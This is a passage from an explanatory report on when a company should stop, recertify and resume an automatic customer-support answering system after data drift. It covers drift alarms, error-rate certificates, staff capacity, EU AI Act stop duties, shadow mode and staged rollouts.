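|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest host is bad from the start | 0.0% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| A certified host gets worse later | 0.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| No cheap host is very bad | 1.2% | 0.0% | Not reported |

The rule protects customers from a bad host that has never passed a check, but not from a certified host that gets worse, because the router keeps using that host until its CUSUM raises an alarm. The 0.4% figure therefore depends on fast detection. The check can also be weak, since the router needed only 12 labelled answers in the simulation. Even if all 12 are right, they don't rule out an error rate of 17% at δ = 10%.

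The router sent queries on unknown tasks to the trusted host, so none of them reached a bad host, even when they made up half of all queries. He et al. assumed that the router could recognise these queries, which is what an open-set gate does. The protection also costs money, and the router is cheaper overall than an algorithm that learns by trying hosts on live queries only if a bad answer costs at least 17 times as much as an ordinary query.

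At the desk, the equivalent rule would send every message on an uncertified topic to staff. It would prevent wrong replies about a new product as long as the gate classified the product as new.

### Which promises cover the undetected window?

The table applies each method to three changes at the desk. "Covered" means the error limit holds for the replies sent before any alarm, except with the method's stated probability of failure.

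| Method | Courier strike | New product | New returns policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting threshold, with or without resets | Only on average | Only on average | Only on average | Labels for past answers, and bursts of errors |
| Bound on the running average | Only on average | Only on average | Only on average | Frequent abstention, and for CSA a limit on drift |
| Reweighting | Covered once the weights are accurate | Not covered | Not covered | New messages to estimate the weights |
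| Separate certificate for each topic | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | More labelled data and a lower answer rate |
| Staff handle every uncertified topic | Not covered by this rule alone | Covered if the gate recognises every new message | Not covered | More work for staff |
| Replies wait for a random check | Covered | Covered | Covered if the checkers know the policy | Delay and many more checks |

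For a live chat, the best available protection combines a certificate for each topic with a gate for unfamiliar messages. This doesn't cover the new returns policy or any new messages that the gate mistakes for old ones. Wrong replies in these cases go out until the company detects the change and stops automatic answering.

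## When should automatic answering stop?

After an alarm, the company should stop automatic answering only if continuing is likely to cost more than stopping. The alarm may be false, and stopping sends 5,000 more messages a day to staff.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose an answer from staff costs h, and a wrong answer costs w in refunds, complaints and repeat contacts. An automatic answer costs almost nothing to produce, so if it is wrong with probability p, its expected cost is pw. Passing the message to staff is cheaper when pw > h, or

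p > h/w.

If a human answer costs $2 and a wrong one costs $20, the break-even error rate is 10%.

After an alarm, the company doesn't know whether the error rate is still 5% or has jumped to 30%. If the probability of a jump is P, the expected error rate is 5% + P × 25%. The desk should stop answering automatically when P passes 20%, because the expected error rate then passes 10%.

The daily costs also justify stopping at a one-in-five chance of a change. Having staff answer the day's 5,000 messages costs $10,000. Without a change, the system's 250 wrong replies cost $5,000, so stopping unnecessarily wastes $5,000 a day. After a change, its 1,500 wrong replies cost $30,000, so continuing wastes $20,000 a day. Because continuing wrongly wastes four times as much as stopping wrongly, the expected losses are equal when the chance of a change is one in five.

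The company can update P after each checked reply. A wrong reply multiplies the odds of a change, P/(1 − P), by 6, and a right one multiplies them by 0.74, the same factors as in CUSUM. If P is 0.1% and staff then find 5 wrong replies among 16, the odds grow by a factor of 270 and P reaches 21%.

### How false alarms affect the decision

An alarm is weak evidence of a change if the detector often raises false ones. If real changes come every T days and false alarms every F days on average, and every change eventually triggers an alarm, then a fraction F/(F + T) of alarms are genuine.

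| Time between false alarms | Genuine alarms, if changes come every 90 days | Genuine alarms, if changes come once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 days | 10% | 3% |
| 100 days | 53% | 22% |
| 1,000 days | 92% | 73% |

At the costs above, an alarm alone justifies stopping only if F is more than a quarter of T. The label-free detectors in the SHIFT-JEV experiments would raise one or two false alarms a day at the desk, so their alarms should trigger a check by staff.

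That check can be small. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being genuine and staff label 20 recent replies at once. Five or more errors would raise P above 20%. The chance of finding that many is 76% if the error rate has jumped to 30%, and 0.3% if it hasn't changed. The check costs about $40, while an unnecessary day without automatic answers costs $5,000.

The 20% rule assumes that the desk can resume as soon as P falls again. If every stop lasts a full day, waiting for more evidence is better. With changes every 90 days, the rule would permit a false alarm every 22.5 days. Compared with one every 100 days, this means about three more false alarms per real change, which together cost $15,500 if each stops the desk for a day. The desk would detect the change after 24 labelled answers instead of 28, which keeps about 230 messages away from the faulty system and saves $920. If each false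 alarm stopped the desk for only an hour, the extra ones would cost about $650, less than the earlier detection saves.

### When staff also make mistakes

If staff get a share e of their answers wrong, a human answer costs h + ew. The break-even error rate becomes h/w + e.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Staff error rate | Break-even error rate | Stop when P passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
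| $20 | 2% | 12% | 28% |
| $20 | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| $10 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| $40 | 0% | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, automatic answering only breaks even in normal times, so any suspicion of a change is a reason to stop.

Staff also have to know about the new returns policy. Otherwise, stopping adds $2 per message and prevents no errors.

The calculation also leaves out the 5% error limit, because it includes only costs. If the company has promised customers or a regulator that it will stay within 5%, it has to stop automatic answering much earlier. With a normal error rate of 4%, the expected rate exceeds 5% once the probability of a jump to 30% exceeds about 4%.

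### Blocking one topic or stopping everything

A full stop is often more than the situation requires. Take the earlier case in which the new returns policy raises the error rate to 30% on only a fifth of the answers. The table compares the daily cost of three responses with the cost when the error rate is 30% on every topic:

| Response | Only returns answers affected | All answers affected |
|---|---|---|
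| Keep answering | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Pass returns questions to staff | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| Stop everything | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In the milder case, a full stop costs as much as doing nothing, while blocking the one topic saves $4,000 a day. To block only that topic, the company has to know where the errors are, and an alarm on the overall error rate doesn't show that. The company could stop all automatic answering until staff have looked at the errors, then reopen the topics that are clearly unaffected.

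Another response is to raise the confidence threshold. This works if errors are concentrated among the less confident answers, which isn't the case after the returns policy changes.

### Does a stricter threshold work after an alarm?

Saeed and colleagues tested this response in 50 simulated streams per environment, with a 10% error limit. When either a CUSUM on the distance from familiar inputs or the test on predicted labels raised an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switched to the stricter of its two certified thresholds. They compared it with a system that kept one threshold throughout. These are the results after the change point:

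| Environment and model | One threshold: answer rate / risk | Switch after alarm: answer rate / risk | Streams over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B | 18.2% / 27.3% | 9.2% / 9.9% | 98% → 44% |
| MMLU, Qwen3-4B | 66.5% / 16.0% | 59.3% / 12.5% | 100% → 84% |
| Very unequal news topics, Qwen3-4B | 93.5% / 8.6% | 86.3% / 5.5% | 20% → 0% |
| Reworded options, Qwen3-0.6B | 63.4% / 10.3% | 51.4% / 9.0% | 60% → 36% |
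| CLINC150, Qwen3-0.6B | 14.0% / 7.2% | 4.6% / 8.6% | 20% → 38% |

The larger model often assigned high confidence to its wrong answers on MMLU, so the stricter threshold removed few of them. The remaining risk of 12.5% is above the desk's break-even rate, so passing these questions to staff would have been cheaper.

More streams broke the 10% limit on CLINC150, where half the requests fit none of the listed intents, but this is partly an effect of small numbers. If each stream had 200 items after the change, as in the detection tests, the system with the switch answered about nine, so a single error put it over the limit. The other system answered about 28, so it took three errors to exceed the limit. With the switch, the average number of wrong answers per stream fell from about 2.0 to 0.8. A company that wants to limit harm would prefer that result, even though more streams broke the limit.

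The system with one threshold also used a different risk score and different calibration data, so some of the improvement may come from those differences rather than from switching. The results cover one training run per model. On the bank requests and financial tweets, both systems answered nothing, with or without an alarm.

### Stopping unless recent answers are certified

The responses so far start with evidence of a change. Drift2Act, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, introduce, also requires evidence that the system is still safe. It works as follows:

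1. It compares the embeddings and entropy of the last 256 inputs with those of earlier ones, and adds calibration errors from labels that have arrived late. From these signals it estimates the probabilities of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, and a shift in one subgroup.
2. It draws a random sample from a window of 1,024 recent answers and requests the correct answers for it. The error rate in the sample plus a statistical margin is the risk certificate, an upper bound on the error rate in the window.
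3. If the certificate is at or below the limit, it chooses between doing nothing, recalibrating, requesting more labels and adapting the model slightly to recent unlabelled inputs. It picks the action with the best expected gain after costs.
4. If the certificate is above the limit, it abstains and hands inputs to a person. It also schedules a rollback (a return to an earlier model version) or retraining, provided enough time has passed since the last one.

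Lamaakal and colleagues estimated the gains in step 3 by simulating each action after artificial shifts. They set the cost of retraining at 12 units, a rollback at 1.5, an adaptation at 1, a handover at 0.3 and each label at 0.05.

Tests of Drift2Act used a 20% error limit and labels that arrived 50 steps late. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and DomainNet contains photographs, sketches and paintings of objects. A violation is a time step when the error rate is above the limit, and recovery is the number of steps from the change until the error rate is back within the limit.

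| Method | Camelyon17: cost | Violations | Recovery | DomainNet: cost | Violations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 4.1 | 63 | 260 |
| Abstain at low confidence | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 12.4 | 27 | 205 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 45.0 | 14 | 132 |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 64.0 | 6 | 110 |
| Drift2Act without its certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 22.5 | 11 | 141 |
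| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 29.8 | 1 | 88 |

Drift2Act had the fewest violations and cost less than half as much as continuous adaptation. On Camelyon17, it intervened unnecessarily in 10% of safe steps, compared with 82% for continuous adaptation.

However, these figures contradict the paper's definitions. If Drift2Act's error rate takes 62 steps to return below the limit, those 62 steps are violations, yet the table lists none. The system that only raises alarms has the same problem, with 46 violations and a recovery time of 210 steps. Lamaakal and colleagues must have measured at least one of the two quantities differently from how they define it, so the table is weak evidence that Drift2Act prevents unsafe answers.

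The stated settings raise a further question. With n labels, the statistical margin is

√[ln(π²n²/(6δₜ)) / (2n)],

where δₜ is the share of the total 5% failure probability that the method allots to step t. Lamaakal and colleagues request at most 64 labels at a time. With 64 labels, the margin is about 31 percentage points even at the first step, and it grows later. A sample without a single error would therefore still be above the 20% limit, and the system would never answer. It needs at least 180 labels without an error at the first step. Either the samples accumulated more labels than the stated maximum, or the experiments used a different margin.

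### What the certificate guarantees

The theorem behind Drift2Act states that, with 95% probability, the system never answers while the error rate in its window is above the limit. But that rate is an average over past answers, and just after an abrupt shift, most of the answers in the window predate it.

Suppose the desk monitors its last 500 answers and stops when their average error rate passes 10%. After k answers at the new rate of 30%, the average is

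5% + 25% × k/500,

which reaches 10% at k = 100. The desk sends about 30 wrong replies during this time, although the guarantee holds throughout.

Drift2Act's window is longer, and it ends 50 steps in the past because labels arrive late. The average in its window would pass 10% after about 255 answers, about 77 of them wrong. With the 20% limit used in the experiments, the average would pass the limit after about 665 answers, 200 of them wrong. The certificate usually exceeds the limit earlier because of its margin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

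A wide margin also causes unnecessary stops. The desk could certify an error rate of at most 10% with 22 correct replies in a row if it used the exact binomial test, which requires fewer labels than Drift2Act's formula. At a normal error rate of 5%, a sample of 22 contains no errors only 32% of the time. Checking 22 of every 500 replies would more than double the current number of checks, and the desk would still fail about two-thirds of its tests. This kind of certificate suits a system that gets many labels quickly or has an error rate far below its limit.

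### Retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes a policy that chooses between these three actions in response to drift. The policy retrains the model only if a detector has found drift, enough labels are available, and the model has measurably got worse. If there are signs of drift but one of these conditions isn't met, the policy alerts a person. A retrained model first goes through two trial stages, and if it performs badly, the policy returns to the previous version.

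The experiments compared this policy with six others on 13 data streams. The results did not support its designers' prediction that it would never be meaningfully worse than the alternatives. When the penalty for retraining was low, frequent retraining worked best. When the penalty was higher, the three-response policy beat periodic retraining, retraining after every alarm and doing nothing on four of the streams, each within a limited range of penalties. It retrained before the real change only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained after every alarm. But at the lowest penalties, removing the trial stages, and with them the rollback, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams.

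None of the three responses stops automatic answering. An alert leaves the current model in service, so if someone at the desk took four hours to react after the jump, about 250 more wrong replies would go out. Rollback helps only if a new model or prompt caused the errors, since an earlier version of the model has no more information about the new returns policy than the current one. The three responses aim to restore accuracy, which takes time, whereas handing questions to staff can prevent wrong replies immediately if enough staff are available.

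### The limit set by human capacity

Staff normally answer the 1,250 messages a day that the system passes to them. Stopping automatic answering entirely would send them 6,250 a day. If they could answer at most 1,500, the queue would grow by 4,750 messages a day. Once automatic answering resumed, they could clear only 250 queued messages a day.

| Response | Messages for staff per day | Queue after 1 day | Time to clear it | Queue after 3 days | Time to clear it |
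|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block returns questions | 2,250 | 750 | 3 days | 2,250 | 9 days |
| Stop everything | 6,250 | 4,750 | 19 days | 14,250 | 57 days |

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, include this delay in the stopping rule. In their model, messages arrive at random, a fixed number of experts work through a queue, and the automatic system switches between more and less reliable states. The best policy passes a message to an expert when

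expected cost of an automatic error ≥ cost of a human answer + k,

where k is the future cost of making the queue one message longer. At the desk, the break-even error rate becomes (h + k)/w.

After a one-day stop, the queue takes 19 days to clear, and each message added to it makes it one message longer until then. If each day of waiting costs the company 20 cents per message, k is $3.80 and the break-even rate is 29%. Handing over more messages then saves hardly anything, even if 30% of the automatic answers are wrong.

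Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy hands fewer messages to staff as the queue grows. The policy hands over more when the automatic system becomes less reliable, but only if the extra cost of errors outweighs that of queueing. Both effects occur together after a jump because staff are busiest when the company needs them most.

The paper also proves a limit that applies to every policy. It depends on the required work, which is the average number of messages that must go to experts to meet the safety standard, weighted by how often the system is in each state. Some policy can meet the standard and keep the average queue finite if the required work is below the experts' capacity. When the required work exceeds that capacity, either the queue grows without bound or the company breaks its standard.

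Suppose safety requires a full stop to automatic answering on a share s of days. The desk must then handle an average of 1,250 + 5,000s messages a day, which reaches its capacity of 1,500 at s = 5%. If automatic answering had to stop for more than about 18 days a year, the desk would need more staff, fewer messages or a looser standard. Even below this limit, the queue can grow to thousands of messages during each stop, because the theorem applies only to the long run.

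The model also omits the delay before detection, because it assumes that the controller always knows how reliable the automatic system currently is. It assumes that workload doesn't affect the experts' error rate and that customers never give up waiting. In practice, hurried experts may make more mistakes, which would raise the break-even rate further.

A company can stop automatic answering even when it lacks the staff to answer every message. It can tell customers that an answer will take longer and have staff start with the messages where a wrong or late answer would do the most damage. This replaces the harm from wrong answers with harm from delays, so the company should estimate both before it needs to choose.

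### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital faced a similar decision about a model from the software company Epic Systems that warned staff about patients who might have sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the patient population and weakened the connection between fever and bacterial sepsis.

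*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The hospitals could see this increase without waiting for diagnoses. The additional alerts were not necessarily false, because hospitals had postponed planned operations and the remaining patients were probably sicker.

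The model only advised the staff who treated patients, so deactivating it gave them no extra decisions to make. They lost an additional warning but saved the time they had spent on alerts. A support desk that stops automatic answering has a harder problem, because someone has to do the work that the system did.

### Legal duties to stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness.

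Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems operate. If they have reason to believe that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay.

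These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

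An ordinary support desk would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides who receives public benefits would. Neither article sets an error rate at which use must stop. A desk could exceed its 5% limit without endangering anyone's health or rights, and a medical system could endanger them even with an average error rate within the limit.

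## What must be shown before automatic answering resumes?

Before automatic answering resumes, the company needs evidence that the system's error rate on the new messages is within the limit. To get that evidence, it has to find out when the change began, set aside data from before the change, label new messages and use them to certify a threshold. The company should then test the system without sending its replies, and return traffic to it in stages.

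### When did the change begin?

An alarm comes some time after the change, so the company has to estimate the change point. CUSUM gives a simple estimate, the last labelled answer at which its sum was zero. This estimate is often late. If the sum is at zero when the error rate jumps to 30%, there is a 34% chance that the next three labelled answers are all correct and the sum stays at zero. If the company checks 2% of answers, the estimate is then at least 150 answers too late.

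*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) gives a range instead. For each candidate time, it simulates streams that change at that time and keeps the candidate unless the real stream's test statistic is unusually high compared with those of the simulated streams. If the alarm is genuine, the range contains the true change point with a probability that the user chooses.

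Staff should recheck replies sent since the earliest plausible change point, because customers may have received wrong ones from then on. For calibration, the company should use only messages that arrived after the latest plausible change point. Leaving out a few messages from after the change does little harm, but including a few from before it could make the threshold too permissive.

When a change is announced, such as a new returns policy, the company already knows its date. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) describes a forecasting method that empties its set of scores after each announced break, so it has no scores to use for the next forecast. A support desk with no scores should not answer automatically until it has new labels.

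### Why old and new data should stay separate

Suppose 700 of the desk's 750 answered calibration examples date from before the change, and 14 of them (2%) are wrong. The other 50 are new, and 10 of them (20%) are wrong. The total is 24 errors in 750, or 3.2%, which passes the binomial test for a 5% limit. But the certificate holds only for a mixture with 93% old messages, and since all future messages will be new, the system will get about one in five of its answers wrong.

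A mixture can also make the threshold too strict. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on the school science questions of ARC Challenge, with a 10% limit and δ = 5%. Their old data came from MMLU-Pro, a harder test. The table shows the answer rate on the science questions:

| Calibration data | 25 new examples | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
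| Old and new together | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

With 500 new examples, adding the old ones cut the answer rate from 70% to 42%. With only 25 new examples, the new data alone could not certify any threshold, because certification at these settings requires at least 29 answers, even if all are correct. Combining the old and new examples still produced a threshold, but without a guarantee for the science questions.

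The company should keep the old data because the old mix of messages may return, for example when a courier strike ends. After a pure concept shift, it can also reuse old messages by correcting their labels. If the returns policy changes but customers ask about returns in the same way as before, last month's questions, paired with the replies that the new policy requires, are as good as new ones.

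### Which messages need labels?

In many systems, an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls the resulting labels selective labels and relates them to verification bias in medicine, where researchers measure a test's accuracy only on patients whom doctors chose to examine further.

Labels taken from complaints, the most tempting source at a support desk, overstate the error rate because customers are more likely to dispute wrong replies than right ones. Suppose 4% of replies are wrong, and customers dispute half of the wrong replies and 2% of the right ones. Then 51% of disputed replies are wrong, although the system is within its limit. The messages that staff normally handle are also a biased sample, because they are the ones on which the model's confidence was low.

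A random sample of answered messages is better, but it can support only the current threshold or a stricter one. It works for a stricter threshold because every message that passes that threshold also passes the current one. It contains no messages below the current threshold, so it can't show whether the company could safely lower the threshold.

Reweighting can sometimes correct the bias, but not for a kind of message that never gets a label. In the simulations of *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), a perfectly calibrated model appeared to overestimate risk when patients without the condition were more likely to get a label. Weighting the labelled cases recovered the true calibration. However, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections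 often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decision.

A pause removes this problem if staff answer every message, because each reply provides a label and the model's confidence no longer affects which messages get one. If staff can answer only 1,500 of the 6,250 daily messages and start with the most urgent, the sample is biased again. The company should pick the calibration messages at random as they arrive and have staff answer those regardless of urgency. Staff shouldn't see the model's choice before they answer, since they might agree with it too readily.

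Random labeling mistakes by staff usually make the threshold stricter. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 57%, and when they flipped 10%, it fell to 9%. The model exceeded its error limit less often in both cases. Systematic mistakes, such as approving replies based on the old returns policy, are more dangerous.

### How many fresh labels are enough?

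Suppose the desk wants to certify its 5% error limit with 95% confidence (δ = 5%), and 3% of the fresh answers turn out to be wrong. The exact binomial test passes only if a true error rate of 5% would produce that few errors or fewer with a probability of at most 5%. With 9 errors in 300 answers, this probability is 6.5%, so the test fails. With 10 errors in 336 answers, it is 4.97%, so the test passes. The desk therefore needs 336 answered examples, which takes 420 labelled messages at an answer rate of 80%.

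| Observed error rate | Answered examples | Labelled messages | Time at 100 labels a day | Time at 1,500 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 74 | 18 hours | 1 hour |
| 2% | 153 | 192 | 1.9 days | 3 hours |
| 3% | 336 | 420 | 4.2 days | 7 hours |
| 4% | about 1,330 | about 1,660 | 17 days | 27 hours |

Even if the true error rate is 3%, the observed rate can be higher, so with 336 answered examples the desk would pass only a little more than half the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it needs about 830 answered examples, which means labelling roughly 1,040 messages.

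Seven hours may also be too short to represent the week, because customers who write on a Monday morning may ask different questions from those who write at the weekend. Labelling 60 random messages a day for a week would take the same amount of work and include both groups.

### Testing until something passes

If a threshold's true error rate is just above 5%, a single test at δ = 5% passes it up to 5% of the time. If the company collects a new sample and tests again after every failure, the chance of at least one pass can reach 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten. Rewording the prompt and testing again also counts as an attempt.

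The company can keep the total risk at 5% by dividing δ among the attempts. If it plans five attempts, each gets 1% and needs just over 600 answered examples instead of 336 when the observed error rate is 3%. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can use 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that, so the sum never exceeds 5%.

Salem and colleagues tested omitting this division across many groups rather than repeated attempts. On MMLU-Pro, which has questions from many subjects, omitting it raised the share of trials that exceeded the error limit from 0.6% to 14.0%. The model answered less than 2% of the questions either way, so the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how a usable system would behave. On ARC Challenge, with only five groups, omitting the division caused no violations.

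*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that adding labels to the same sample and testing again also inflates false positives, unless the test remains valid whenever the user stops. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) provides such a method, based on betting. At the desk, the company could start with a wealth of 1, multiply it by 0.97/0.95 = 1.02 for every right answer and by 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 for every wrong one, and certify the threshold when wealth reaches 20. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the company can check the result after every label. At an observed error rate of 3%, this takes about 613 answered examples, roughly as many as a plan for five attempts requires.

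If the company sets a maximum number of labels in advance, it can lower the target of 20. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds* simulates many streams in which the null hypothesis is true, records the highest wealth in each, and uses an upper quantile of these maxima as the target.

### What happened with 160 examples?

Saeed and colleagues retrained their two models on new kinds of data in sequence, then certified thresholds on 160 held-out items per kind, with a 10% limit and δ = 10%. They report one training run per model:

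| Test data | Qwen3-0.6B: accuracy | Answer rate / risk | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Answer rate / risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 76.5% | 64.5% / 11.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% / 4.7% |
| Requests with "none of the above" (CLINC150) | 89.0% | 44.5% / 4.5% | 96.3% | 67.0% / 3.5% |
| Financial tweets | 60.2% | 1.2% / 40% | 69.7% | 7.3% / 27.3% |
| Bank requests | 56.0% | 0% | 68.0% | 0% |

Recertification helped on CLINC150. With the threshold from the original tasks, neither retrained model answered any of these requests, but with a new threshold they answered 44.5% and 67% while staying within the error limit.

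The smaller model exceeded the limit on the original tasks, but not by enough to prove that its threshold was bad. It answered 258 of 400 test items and got about 30 wrong. A true error rate of 10% would produce 26 errors, give or take about five. Its 40% error rate on financial tweets is even less certain because it comes from only five answers, two of them wrong. The larger model's error rate on the tweets is less likely to be due to chance. It got 6 of 22 wrong, and a true rate of 10% would produce at least that many errors only about 2% of the time.

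These tweet results probably don't come from a threshold certified on tweets. A threshold that lets through 1.2% or 7.3% of inputs would pass about 2 or 12 of the 160 certification items, but certification requires at least 22 correct answers. The system may have assigned some tweets to another kind of data and applied the threshold for that data. If so, a certificate is reliable only if the system correctly decides which inputs it covers.

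Saeed and colleagues conclude that certification on 160 items is fragile and recommend larger sets. With 160 labelled messages, the desk would have about 128 answered ones and could certify its 5% limit only if at most two of those answers were wrong.

The order of testing also matters with small samples. In one of the earlier SHIFT-JEV runs at a 5% limit, the strictest threshold failed and ended the fixed sequence, although later thresholds would have passed. Very strict thresholds let through so few examples that, even without any errors, there may be too few to show that the error rate is within the limit. The company should start with a threshold that enough messages will pass, and choose it using separate data.

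### When must the model be retrained?

Recalibration only changes which answers the system sends, so it works if the model is still right when it is most confident. The company can check this by sorting the fresh labelled messages by confidence and counting the errors among the top few dozen. If 30% of those are wrong, as with the smaller SHIFT-JEV model's most confident decisions on bank requests and tweets, no useful threshold exists.

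Recalibration can become useless after a fairly small change in the correct answers. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), recalibrating on fresh labels after a shift of 5% severity restored precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) to 91.3% but roughly halved the answer rate. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system answered nothing.

A drift alarm alone doesn't show that retraining is necessary. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the quality scores of white wines, then tested them on red wines. A martingale that measured only the distance from known wines detected the switch after a median of 29 wines. A martingale based on a random forest's prediction errors took about 70. The error-based martingale is the better signal for retraining because, as Vovk and colleagues point out, it doesn't react to a covariate shift that the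 model can handle.

Retraining doesn't always make certification possible either. Training on 300 labelled bank requests raised the smaller SHIFT-JEV model's accuracy on bank requests from 18% to 47%. Accuracy reached 56% by the end of the training sequence, which was still too low for any threshold to pass at a 10% limit.

Retraining also needs more labels, because the company can't certify a model on its own training examples. For each new kind of data, Saeed and colleagues used 300 items for training, 100 for deciding whether to keep the update, and the 160 for certification. The larger model gained 2.5 to 7.5 points on the financial tweets, but 80 test items were too few to confirm such small gains, so the procedure rejected the update in all three runs. Training methods without this test ended with 69–73% accuracy on the tweets, compared with 66%.

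At a desk that uses a general language model, updating the prompt or the standard replies may be enough to fix outdated answers. The company still has to certify a new threshold afterwards, because changing the prompt can invalidate the old threshold.

### Running the system without sending its replies

In shadow mode, the system processes live messages and records its replies, but customers receive only replies from staff. The company also uses this mode to collect calibration data during a pause. After fixing the new threshold, it runs shadow mode for a further period to test the complete system that customers would encounter, including the prompt, the list of replies and the gate.

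Shadow mode can find faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests found 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Faults in how the software retried failed actions appeared only in shadow mode, under live timing.

Shadow mode also lets the company detect another change before it does harm. If staff answer 1,500 random messages a day, about 1,200 of those answers can be used to check a reply the system would have sent. CUSUM needs about 28 of these checks to detect a jump to 30%, which takes 34 minutes.

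But customers never react to a shadow reply, because they never see it. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers, reports that shadow mode therefore can't evaluate products with a feedback loop. At the desk, shadow mode wouldn't show whether a correct reply confuses customers and makes them write again.

### Returning in stages

Software companies usually follow shadow mode with a canary release, in which a new version handles a small share of the traffic first. The desk could let the system answer a random 5% of the messages that pass its threshold, then 20%, 50% and finally all of them. If staff keep checking 100 answers a day, they check a much larger share in the early stages, and fewer customers receive wrong replies before an alarm:

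| Share of traffic | Answers a day | Share checked | Wrong answers before the alarm, after a jump to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 40% | 21 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 10% | 85 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 4% | 213 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 2% | 427 |

The alarm takes just under seven hours to detect a severe fault in every stage, so one day per stage is usually enough. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about four and a half days. After a full stop, the desk may not be able to wait that long, because staff must still answer about 6,000 messages a day in the first stage. If the desk blocked only returns questions, it can proceed more slowly.

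Another approach, from *Towards Enterprise-Ready AI Deployments* (2019), is to start with a high confidence threshold and lower it as results come in. This sends the safest replies first, but their error rate is weak evidence about the less confident replies that follow. Selecting replies at random avoids this bias. If the company lowers the threshold step by step, it should certify each level in advance.

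The company also needs a way to roll back. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring a model together with everything it depends on, which at the desk includes the prompt, the threshold, the list of replies and the gate's stored embeddings. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a similar sequence of offline replay, shadow mode and canary release for software agents, followed by continuous calibration and a kill switch that drift triggers automatically.

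### If the stream changes again

The data can change again while the company is still collecting labels. If changes come at random, every T days on average, the chance of at least one during D days is

1 − e^(−D/T).

If a change occurs every 30 days on average, the chance of another change during certification is 13% at 100 labels a day and an observed error rate of 3%, when the desk needs 4.2 days to certify. At an observed rate of 4%, certification takes 17 days and the chance is about 43%. With 1,500 labels a day, the chance at the 3% error rate falls to about 1%. Faster labelling therefore also makes the certificate more likely to still be valid when the company receives it.

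A second change would leave the fresh calibration set with another mixture of data from before and after a change, so the company should keep its drift monitors running and record when each message arrived. If a monitor raises an alarm, the company has to discard the labels from before the new change point and start again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* notes a similar problem with canary releases under drift, where the data used to compare the two versions are shifting and the drift may have corrupted the new version.

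The monitors also need new reference data before the system resumes. If the courier strike continues, a test that compares predicted replies with the mix from before the strike would raise an alarm almost immediately.
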